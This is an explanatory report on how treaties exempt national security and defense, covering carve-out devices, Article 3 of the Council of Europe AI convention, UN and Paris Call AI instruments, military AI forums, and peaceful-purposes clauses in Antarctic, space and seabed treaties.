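# National security exceptions, reservations and carve-outs in AI agreements

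## How treaties make room for national security

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. When states negotiate one that touches their armed forces or intelligence services, some of them usually ask for a provision that exempts those services from part or all of it. Such a provision is generally called a carve-out, although some lawyers use the term more narrowly. *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule* (Viñuales, 2016) lists carve-outs as one of seven techniques for keeping a situation outside a rule, alongside scope clauses, flexibilities, derogations, exceptions, excuses and circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. Several of these can produce the same practical result, but they differ in when they take effect, who decides whether they apply and what a government has to prove. Those differences largely determine how much of a treaty still binds a government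 that invokes national security.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the basic rules on treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which establishes the treaty's form and content, according to DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. Adoption does not bind any state. Signature usually doesn't either, because most major treaties must then be ratified. Ratification is a formal act, often following a vote in parliament, by which a state consents to the treaty internationally. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

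A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty enters into force on the date set in its text or when a condition in the text is met, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets neither, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound.

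A country can sign a treaty years before the treaty binds it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, but it entered into force only in late 1994. START II, its 1993 successor, never entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalog written for the US Congress.

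Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, and it covers the party's entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. A party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform. The party is the state as a whole, and the Vienna Convention has no separate rule for defense ministries or intelligence agencies. A treaty that does not mention them therefore normally covers them, and a government that wants a different result must use one of the methods described below.

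### Why governments resist rules on defense and intelligence

Governments want to keep their freedom of action, and treaties are hard to leave. In a 2000 report on reservations for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, Alain Pellet described treaties as "voluntary traps" from which states can escape only under stringent conditions. States therefore try to limit their obligations in advance. Pellet found this tendency strongest where a treaty deals with sensitive matters or imposes heavy burdens, and where a single set of rules would bind states in very different positions. Defense fits both descriptions. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, American critics of arms control argue similarly that the United States should not limit its own forces in exchange for a promise that others might do the same, and that without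 strict enforcement it may end up complying alone.

A state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it, so the fear that rivals will cheat does not by itself explain why states refuse to be bound. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the difficulty is what else inspections would reveal. They model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that might monitor it. A deal holds only if the reward for complying, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Inspections raise that chance, but they may also show the inspecting state where to strike or which forces are weak. If they reveal too much, the inspecting state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Where this trade-off is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

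The historical cases fit this pattern. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the inspections never reassured the outside world. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through ordinary espionage. The explanation rests on three settings, these two and the Cold War, but together they account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries.

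Secrecy is an obstacle only for governments that want an agreement in the first place. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, treats that willingness as a condition to settle before verification. Much technology also has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to restrain competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits.

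### The devices and how they differ

A scope exclusion is a clause that places a subject, such as national defense, entirely outside the treaty. The negotiators write it into the text, it covers every party from the first day, and no government has to invoke it. *Permission to Act* (Henckels, 2020) gives an example from an investment treaty between Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, under which certain energy concessions "shall not be covered by this Agreement". A peaceful-purposes clause is also part of the drafted text, but it restricts military activity by reserving a place, material or technology for peaceful use.

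A security exception leaves a treaty duty in place but lets a party depart from it to protect its security. The wording determines how much room the party has. Under the 1995 investment treaty between Germany and India, a party may impose restrictions "to the extent necessary" for its essential security interests, and a tribunal can examine whether they were necessary. The 2012 US model investment treaty refers instead to measures that the party "considers necessary". Such an exception is self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known example. A court or panel may still carry out a good-faith review, which checks only that the state acted honestly and that the measure has a plausible link to its security. Some treaties try to rule out even this review. A footnote in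 the trade agreement between the United States and Peru, for example, requires any tribunal to find that the security exception applies once a party has invoked it.

Exclusions and exceptions can permit the same conduct, but Bartels and Paddeu (2020), who edited a book on exceptions in international law, identify several consequences of the difference between them. A state that relies on an exception ordinarily has to prove that its conditions hold, whereas a complaining state has to prove that the treaty covered the conduct at all. Tribunals also tend to look at scope first, then at the duty, and at exceptions last. Finally, an exception implies that the conduct needs a justification, while an exclusion does not. Killing a person in self-defense needs a justification in a way that killing a mosquito does not, though both may be lawful.

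Henckels disagrees in part, arguing that an exception is a permission that limits the treaty's commands, so a tribunal should decide at the outset whether it applies and not treat it as a defense to a breach. An article's title is an unreliable guide to whether a clause is an exception or an exclusion. The article headed "General Exceptions" in the investment treaty between Canada and China contains both.

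A derogation is a temporary, declared suspension of some duties in an emergency, within limits that the treaty sets. The classic clause, in the European Convention on Human Rights, applies only in a war or other public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". It allows only measures that the situation strictly requires, and the government must report those measures and its reasons. Other parties remain bound while the derogation lasts.

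A reservation is a statement by which a state, when joining a treaty, excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but twelve months of silence generally counts as acceptance. Reservations are reciprocal, so when a party that accepts one deals with the reserving state, its own obligations under the same provision change to the same extent. An understanding explains how a state interprets a provision, without claiming to change it. A government's label does not determine whether its statement is a reservation or an understanding, because the legal definition of a reservation covers a statement "however phrased or named".

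In a 1952 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Zoričić blurred the line between reservations and exclusions by defining a reservation as a provision that the parties agree between them, which is closer to a description of an exclusion. Pellet illustrated the difference in the report to the International Law Commission by comparing two treaties on settling disputes. The European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes excludes, for all parties, disputes that fall solely within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Revised General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes covers such disputes unless a particular state makes a reservation when it joins.

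Withdrawal ends a state's participation in a treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state must withdraw from all of it rather than from a single article. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause. Without one, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Suspension temporarily stops performance of a treaty without ending it. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, and that Russia announced in February 2023 that it would suspend its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

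| Device | When it operates | Who decides | Often confused with | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | At drafting | The negotiating states together | A reservation with the same content | An exclusion covers every party; a reservation changes the treaty only for the state that makes it and in its dealings with others |
| Security exception | When a party invokes it | The invoking state, then any court or panel with power to review | Scope exclusion | Under an exception the treaty still applies, and the state may have to justify its conduct |
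| Derogation | In an emergency | The state, within the treaty's limits | Security exception | A derogation is temporary and the state must declare it; an exception may be available in ordinary times |
| Reservation | On joining | The joining state, subject to the treaty's limits and other states' objections | Understanding | A reservation changes a duty; an understanding only interprets it |
| Withdrawal | On leaving | The departing state, usually after notice | Suspension | Withdrawal ends the state's duties under the treaty; suspension interrupts them |

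### Frontier AI and the absence of a treaty

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, so the same model may draft contracts for a company and sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. Developers produce such a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. Regulators find this measure convenient because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. However, it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and regulators cannot tell from it who will use the model or for what.

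As of December 2026, no binding treaty on frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first binding treaty of its kind. The convention had 21 signatories by June, but it sets no limits on training runs. Private groups have published draft treaties on superintelligence, but these have no parties. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many discussions of military AI in 2025 were still about terminology and identifying concerns. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, states had not agreed whether any new rules should be legally binding.

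### A classified training run

A hypothetical case makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose a treaty requires its parties to notify every training run above 10^25 FLOP, to test the resulting model before use, and to admit inspectors. It has no carve-out. After it enters into force, the defense ministry of one party trains a model in a classified data center on the state's own territory, using 15,000 chips of the H100 class (Nvidia processors built for AI work) for 100 days. Each chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64×10^6 seconds:

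15,000 × (4×10^14) × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 5×10^25 FLOP

The run passes the threshold on its twentieth day and finishes at about five times the limit.

All three duties bind the ministry. Notification would reveal that the program exists and roughly how large it is, testing would reveal what the model can do, and inspectors would see the building and perhaps any other work done there. A government might therefore accept notification but refuse inspections.

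Its lawyers would have few strong arguments. A domestic secrecy law is not a defence, for the reason already given. They could argue that "training run" covers only civilian runs, but the ordinary meaning of the words is broader, so they would have to establish that the parties intended this special meaning. If the ministry had finished the run before the treaty entered into force, the duty to notify would normally not apply to it. The duty to test might still apply if the ministry first used the model after that date.

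General international law gives states some last resorts for escaping a treaty obligation. Bartels and Paddeu list six circumstances that can make otherwise unlawful conduct lawful: consent, self-defense, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A planned 100-day training run fits none of them easily. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave or suspend a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Rapid progress by rivals would be hard to call unforeseen, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty now would expect it.

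A carve-out would change the result, and the effect depends heavily on which device is used. Under a scope exclusion for national defense, the ministry would owe the other parties nothing and would not have to tell them about the run. Under a security exception, the duties would still apply, and the state would have to defend its silence if challenged. But unless the treaty requires governments to report their use of the exception, other parties might never learn that there is something to challenge. A derogation would require a real emergency and a public declaration, which would alert rivals. A reservation to the inspection article would leave notification and testing in place, and the state would lose its own right to inspect the parties that accepted the reservation. Withdrawal would come too late to help if the twelve-month notice rule applied, because a run that began on the day of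 the notice would end more than eight months before the treaty ceased to bind.

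## AI instruments that leave out defense and national security

Most general agreements on AI leave military work out. The most detailed example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the European Union (EU). Parties to the convention must keep AI activities consistent with human rights, try to prevent the use of AI to undermine courts and other democratic institutions, manage risks, and give people a way to complain. These duties apply to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The drafters meant to cover a system's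 entire lifecycle, from planning and model building to retirement, but Article 3 excludes three areas.

### The three exclusions in Article 3

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. The exemption is broad because an activity only has to relate to the protection of security interests, and the government does not have to show that it needs the exemption. However, the paragraph has no self-judging wording, so another party could argue that a particular program has nothing to do with national security. That party could not force the dispute before a court, since Article 29 provides only for negotiation or another peaceful means that the parties choose.

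The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is not an authoritative interpretation, but it records what the drafters intended. They meant the exemption in paragraph 2 to apply regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers a private contractor as well as the agency that hired it. They also meant it to apply "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system stays within the treaty for its other purposes. If one agency uses a model to look for foreign spies and another uses the same model to process benefit claims, the treaty still covers the benefit claims. It also covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

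Parties keep some duties under paragraph 2, which they accepted "with the understanding that" security activities comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. According to the explanatory report, an activity that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Where the relevant human rights treaties require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Those treaties, which bind only the governments that have joined them, include the European and American human rights conventions and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

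Nearly all of this law already bound the government before it joined the AI convention. A government that relies on paragraph 2 does not have to meet the duties the convention adds, including risk assessments, records that let people contest a decision, and supervision by an independent national body. Each party must report periodically to the others, but only on how it carries out paragraph 1, which sets out what the convention covers. A government therefore does not have to disclose that it has relied on paragraph 2.

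Paragraph 4, on defense, is a single sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Parties have no choice about this exclusion, and it carries no condition about human rights or democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds only that other international law still covers AI activities relating to defense. The treaty defines neither "national defence" nor "national security interests". A military intelligence program could plausibly fall under either term, and its government would have reason to prefer paragraph 4.

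The exemption in paragraph 3 depends on a system's stage of development rather than on who will use it. The convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It still calls on parties to enable controlled environments for testing and requires them to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. The drafters expected that, in principle, a system would comply with the convention once it was made available, including in its design and development.

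For frontier AI, paragraph 3 may matter more than the two security clauses. A company that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory is doing research and development, so a treaty with this clause would ordinarily not cover the training run, even if no military or intelligence agency was involved. The text also leaves open whether a model is "available for use" when only the developer's own staff use it.

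### How the negotiators arrived at this wording

A committee of Council of Europe member states drafted the convention. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations, along with 68 representatives of civil society and industry. In December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with four competing versions of the national security clause. The negotiators had settled on a single text by March 2024, when the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, 2024) went to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. The Committee of Ministers represents the member governments, and the Assembly consists of members of national parliaments.

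The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), proposed narrowing the convention's exclusions by deleting the one for defense and moving defense into paragraph 2, under a test of necessity. The Assembly adopted the opinion on April 18 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The ministers adopted the convention a month later without either change.

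| Version of the national security clause | Required link to national security | Role of international law |
|---|---|---|
| Options A and A2, December 2023 | The activity protects, or seeks to protect, "essential" interests | The exemption applies only "if" the activity complies |
| Option B, December 2023 | The party "determines" that its measures are necessary | Measures must be consistent with the party's obligations |
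| Option C, December 2023 | The activity is "necessary" to protect "essential" interests | The exemption applies only "if" the activity complies |
| Assembly proposal, April 2024 | The activity is "necessary" to protect security or defense interests | The exemption applies only "if" the activity complies |
| Final text, May 2024 | The activity is "related to" the protection of security interests | Parties accept the exemption "with the understanding that" the activity complies |

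The negotiators did not adopt Option B, which would have created a self-judging exception, but they chose loose wording in other respects. The final text has no necessity requirement, and the interests no longer have to be "essential". The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may matter too. Under the earlier wording, a surveillance program that violated human rights law would have lost its exemption, and the whole convention would have applied to it. Under the final wording, a government can argue that the phrase only records an expectation. On that reading, an unlawful program would breach human rights law but not the AI convention.

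The defense exclusion also became broader. The December draft excluded activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", so a government relying on that clause would have had to identify a system and the defense purpose it was used for. The final text excludes "matters" relating to national defense.

Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel argued for leaving the private sector out of the convention. They also write that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI systems developed exclusively for national security and defense, to match Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act. The adopted text omits the word "exclusively", so its exclusion is broader than the one the Commission sought.

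Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, object to all three exclusions. They argue that a blanket exemption for national security departs from the practice of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a particular restriction is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. They argue that the research exclusion prevents any early check on whether a technology complies with human rights. Against the defense exclusion, they point out that military technologies are often later put to civilian use. They recommend that governments voluntarily apply the convention to research and defense as far as possible, which paragraphs 3 and 4 do not prevent.

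Other critics doubted that the convention would bind governments to much. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called its principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats". SecurityWeek, which quoted her, singled out paragraph 2, arguing that a government can describe almost anything as a national security matter when international tensions are high. That criticism is a fair prediction of how governments will behave, although their critics can cite the explanatory report against the broadest claims.

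### Signatures and ratifications

By October 23, 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Canada, Japan and Ukraine. China and Russia have not signed, and no EU country has signed in its own name. Only the EU has ratified the convention, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

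The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three, and four more signatories must ratify. Even if all four did so in December 2026, the waiting period in Article 30 would delay entry into force until April 1, 2027.

The convention offers limited evidence about security exclusions because only the EU has ratified it. The EU has no army of its own, so no government has yet relied on the exclusions to keep a military program outside a treaty in force. The EU has also declared that it will meet its obligations regarding private companies through the AI Act, which has its own military exclusion. The convention permits no reservations on security matters, so every party will have the same exclusions.

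### The non-military limit at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly made a similar exclusion in March 2024, when it adopted by consensus its first general resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, defined for the purposes of the resolution as systems in the non-military domain whose life cycle includes design, development, testing and use. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the exclusion did not release any state from a legal duty, but it gave diplomats wording they could reuse.

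In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel has 40 experts who summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others.

This boundary is awkward for a scientific body. The experts can assess research on the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, but an armed force's adaptation of one of those models falls outside the mandate, even if it has the same flaws. The panel could still describe those flaws by studying the civilian version. It would have more trouble with a model that a defense ministry built from scratch, because there would be no civilian version to study.

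### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, a declaration on frontier models by political leaders and company executives, has no military exclusion and does not mention military, defense or intelligence systems. The text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists risks including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over AI. Developers promise to be able to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This promise covers a stage that paragraph 3 of the Council of Europe convention largely leaves out.

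Because the pledges don't mention defense, a reader could take them to apply to everyone who develops frontier models. If so, a signatory company that trains a model for an army would have to be able to shut the model down while it remained under the company's control. It is less clear whether a defense ministry that trains its own model counts as a "developer." The signatories may instead have avoided the subject, which is common in declarations that diplomats negotiate quickly.

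Governments could in any case shield classified work in several ways. They promise to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of evaluations. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Competent national authorities establish or recognize the safety standards, so a government could recognize a separate standard for its armed forces.

The declaration is not a binding treaty, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Participation was also modest. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies on the first day. The Dutch list, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine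 companies. Neither list included the United States or China. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch text adds "verification", a difference that matters for defense programs.

### The separate military track

Governments discuss military AI in other forums, most of which produce political commitments. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states commit to legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing, training for personnel, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures apply to both the development and use of military AI. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it does not provide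 for inspections or limit training runs.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in the same month. Both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Support among the leading military powers has fallen even though none of the three documents is legally binding.

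Talks on autonomous weapons could in principle lead to binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The participants decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The talks also cover only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so a general-purpose model becomes relevant only when someone builds it into such a weapon.

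The General Assembly opened a broader discussion in December 2024 by adopting a resolution on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. In a follow-up resolution, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These exchanges let governments compare positions but cannot impose duties on them.

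The two leading AI powers have also dealt with military uses of AI directly. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Leaders can reach an understanding more easily than a treaty, but they can also abandon it more easily. The understanding also concerns decisions to act, so a government could keep a human in every such decision and still train any model it liked to advise that person.

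### Testing the reasons for exclusion

Governments and drafters usually justify excluding defense on one of three grounds, of which a limited mandate has the clearest legal basis. The Statute of the Council of Europe, its founding treaty, places matters relating to national defense outside the organization's scope. The drafters of the AI convention took the language of paragraph 4 from the Statute, and the European Commission (2025) gave the same explanation when it proposed that the EU join the convention. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also stresses that the convention's origin in the Council of Europe affected its scope.

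The Statute's bar on defense matters accounts for paragraph 4, but the Statute has no similar bar on national security that would account for paragraph 2. Babická and Giacomin add that the organization does have authority over human rights, and that its human rights law continues to apply to defense activities. The Parliamentary Assembly evidently did not think the Statute required a separate exclusion, since it voted to delete one. Lack of authority is an even weaker explanation at the UN, because the UN Charter expressly allows the General Assembly to consider disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and the General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI. Governments chose its non-military limit as a way to divide the work.

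A more practical argument is that exclusions bring in more states. The General Assembly adopted its non-military resolution by consensus, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature. Fewer than half of the countries at the 2026 REAIM summit signed its document on military AI. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because the agreements differ in date and subject, and US policy changed between 2024 and 2026. Signing is also much easier than ratifying, and more than two years after the convention opened for signature, no state had accepted its duties in full.

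Finally, governments point out that existing law already governs armed forces. International humanitarian law, which regulates armed conflict, restricts whom and what a military may attack, whether or not it uses AI. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, to check whether using it would be unlawful. That review would catch a targeting system that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the review is poorly suited to a general-purpose model, which may not count as a weapon when its developers train it. The protocol also does not require a government to notify others of a large training run or to test whether a model would evade human control.

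The objection to all three arguments is that general-purpose development falls between the civilian and military tracks. Under the Council of Europe convention, this can happen to a model that a company trains for both civilian and military customers. Paragraph 3 keeps most of the development outside the convention until the company makes the model available. After that, the convention covers the model's civilian uses, while the exclusions exempt its work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The military forums take up questions such as whether a human approved an attack, which arise after the model has been trained.

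Two instruments partly fill the gap. The Political Declaration applies to the development of military AI, and the Paris Call covers training by the companies that signed it. Both are voluntary, and neither has the support of both the United States and China. The objection is therefore correct about binding rules, but overstated if it implies that governments have ignored development altogether.

How much this gap matters depends on the treaty's purpose. The Council of Europe wrote its convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the explanatory report says the convention is not intended to regulate AI technology as such. The convention can still achieve much of its purpose in hospitals, schools and welfare offices without covering armies. But copying Article 3 into a treaty on dangerous training runs could make that treaty largely ineffective, as a later section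 discusses.

### The classified run under Article 3

Suppose the hypothetical treaty on training runs had copied Article 3. Paragraph 4 would exempt the defense ministry's run of about 5×10^25 FLOP, so the ministry would owe the other parties no notification, test results or inspection. If an intelligence agency had carried out the run, its government could rely on paragraph 2, subject to human rights law, which does not limit the size of a training run. If a civilian laboratory did the work instead, paragraph 3 would ordinarily exclude it until someone made the model available for use. If the state later offered the model to its health service, the treaty would cover that use, but the other parties would have lost the chance to inspect the run while it was under way.

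## Clauses that reserve a place or technology for peaceful purposes

A peaceful-purposes clause is meant to keep the armed forces away from a place, material or technology, whereas Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention exempts the armed forces from the treaty's duties. How far the clause restricts them depends on what "peaceful" means. Some lawyers take it to mean non-military, so that the clause bars all military activity, even if it is purely defensive. Others take it to mean non-aggressive, so that the clause bars only the threats and uses of force that the UN Charter already prohibits. An army radar station that watches for incoming aircraft would break the clause only on the first reading.

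The UN Charter already binds almost every state, so reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" adds little to existing law. A clause read that way leaves armed forces nearly as free as a carve-out would. Treaties on Antarctica, outer space, the seabed and the high seas all contain the word "peaceful", but their texts do not all support the same reading.

### Antarctica

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), which twelve states signed in December 1959, has the clearest non-military clause. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It lists military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests as examples, so the ban also covers other military measures. A second paragraph allows military personnel and equipment "for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". The treaty would not need this permission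 if "peaceful" meant only "non-aggressive", because using soldiers to fly scientists to a research station is not aggression.

Whether soldiers are allowed therefore depends on what they are doing. The US military has carried people and supplies to American research stations since the 1950s, and the armed forces of Argentina and Chile run their own stations. The treaty also preserves every state's rights on the high seas south of 60°S, so it does not stop warships from sailing there.

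Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each original signatory, and any later party that does substantial research on the continent, appoint observers to check compliance. The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas. They may inspect stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading, and may observe from the air. A government that plans to bring in military personnel or equipment must notify the others in advance. The treaty has no security exception that would let a government close a building to inspectors. It relies on inspection much more than on courts, since a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to that dispute agrees.

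The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty gave up little. Antarctica was remote and had no important military bases. Several signatories claimed parts of it, but Article IV froze those claims without requiring anyone to renounce them. A government could therefore accept inspectors at its stations without conceding that the land belonged to someone else.

### Outer space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty applies the Antarctic approach to the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to orbits around the Earth. The second paragraph of Article IV requires states to use celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and maneuvers but, like the Antarctic Treaty, allows military personnel to do peaceful work. Buzz Aldrin, for example, was a serving Air Force officer when he walked on the Moon in 1969. The first paragraph bans only nuclear weapons and other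 weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* noted this difference in 1978 and called the treaty's use of the peaceful-purposes concept not entirely consistent.

The text of the Outer Space Treaty makes it hard to argue that the treaty bans every type of weapon in space. Some analysts do argue this, based on the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. But the article that reserves a place exclusively for peaceful purposes does not extend that restriction to orbit. Article III requires activities in space to comply with international law, including the UN Charter, which fits the reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". In line with that reading, states use military satellites to take photographs, relay orders and guide weapons,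 and the US military runs the GPS navigation system. Ballistic missiles may also pass through space on the way to their targets, even if they carry nuclear warheads.

The negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* helps explain why governments agreed. The United States proposed international verification of rocket tests in 1957, but the Soviet Union, which was then testing its first intercontinental missile, refused. For several years the Soviet Union would not agree to restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition in 1963, and that October the General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The United States supported the resolution even though it had no provisions for verification, because it judged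 that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had anything on the Moon to dismantle. The Outer Space Treaty opens stations there to visits by other parties, but only on the basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. This is a weaker right than the one in the Antarctic Treaty. The Outer Space Treaty provides no right to inspect satellites.

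### The seabed

Two years later, the superpowers disagreed openly about whether to ban all military use of the ocean floor. According to the history in *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Soviet draft of March 1969 would have completely demilitarized the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast and opened all installations there to inspection. The American draft of May would have banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

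The United States objected to the Soviet text because it considered its submarine surveillance systems, which were fixed to the ocean floor, essential to its defense. It also argued that nobody could verify complete demilitarization, because many kinds of activity were already under way on the seabed and many states claimed jurisdiction over parts of it. A ban on nuclear installations would be easier to verify, because any structure that could handle nuclear devices would be large, elaborate, and hard to install in secret. A state would also have to build several, since one or two weapons would not be worth the risk of breaking the treaty.

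The United States largely prevailed. The treaty text, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative reproduces as *Seabed Treaty* (NTI), mentions peaceful purposes only in its preamble. Its operative ban covers weapons of mass destruction and facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using" them. Listening devices, conventional weapons and military cables remained lawful. Each party may observe what others do on the seabed as long as it does not interfere. If doubts persist, the states concerned must cooperate on further steps, which may include inspection. Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 judged the treaty effective, but that is weak evidence of restraint. Few governments had much reason to build what the treaty banned, because submarines already carried nuclear missiles and, unlike seabed installations, could move.

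### The law of the sea convention

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has the broadest language and the weakest effect. Article 88 reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, and Article 141 opens the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but neither lists any forbidden measures. Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", comes closest to defining the term. It requires parties to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the UN Charter.

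Other parts of the convention support this non-aggressive reading. Article 95 gives warships on the high seas immunity from the jurisdiction of other states, which would make little sense if warships had no right to be there. The non-military reading is somewhat stronger for the deep seabed, because Article 141 uses the word "exclusively", but it is still hard to establish without a list of prohibited military activities like the one in the Antarctic Treaty.

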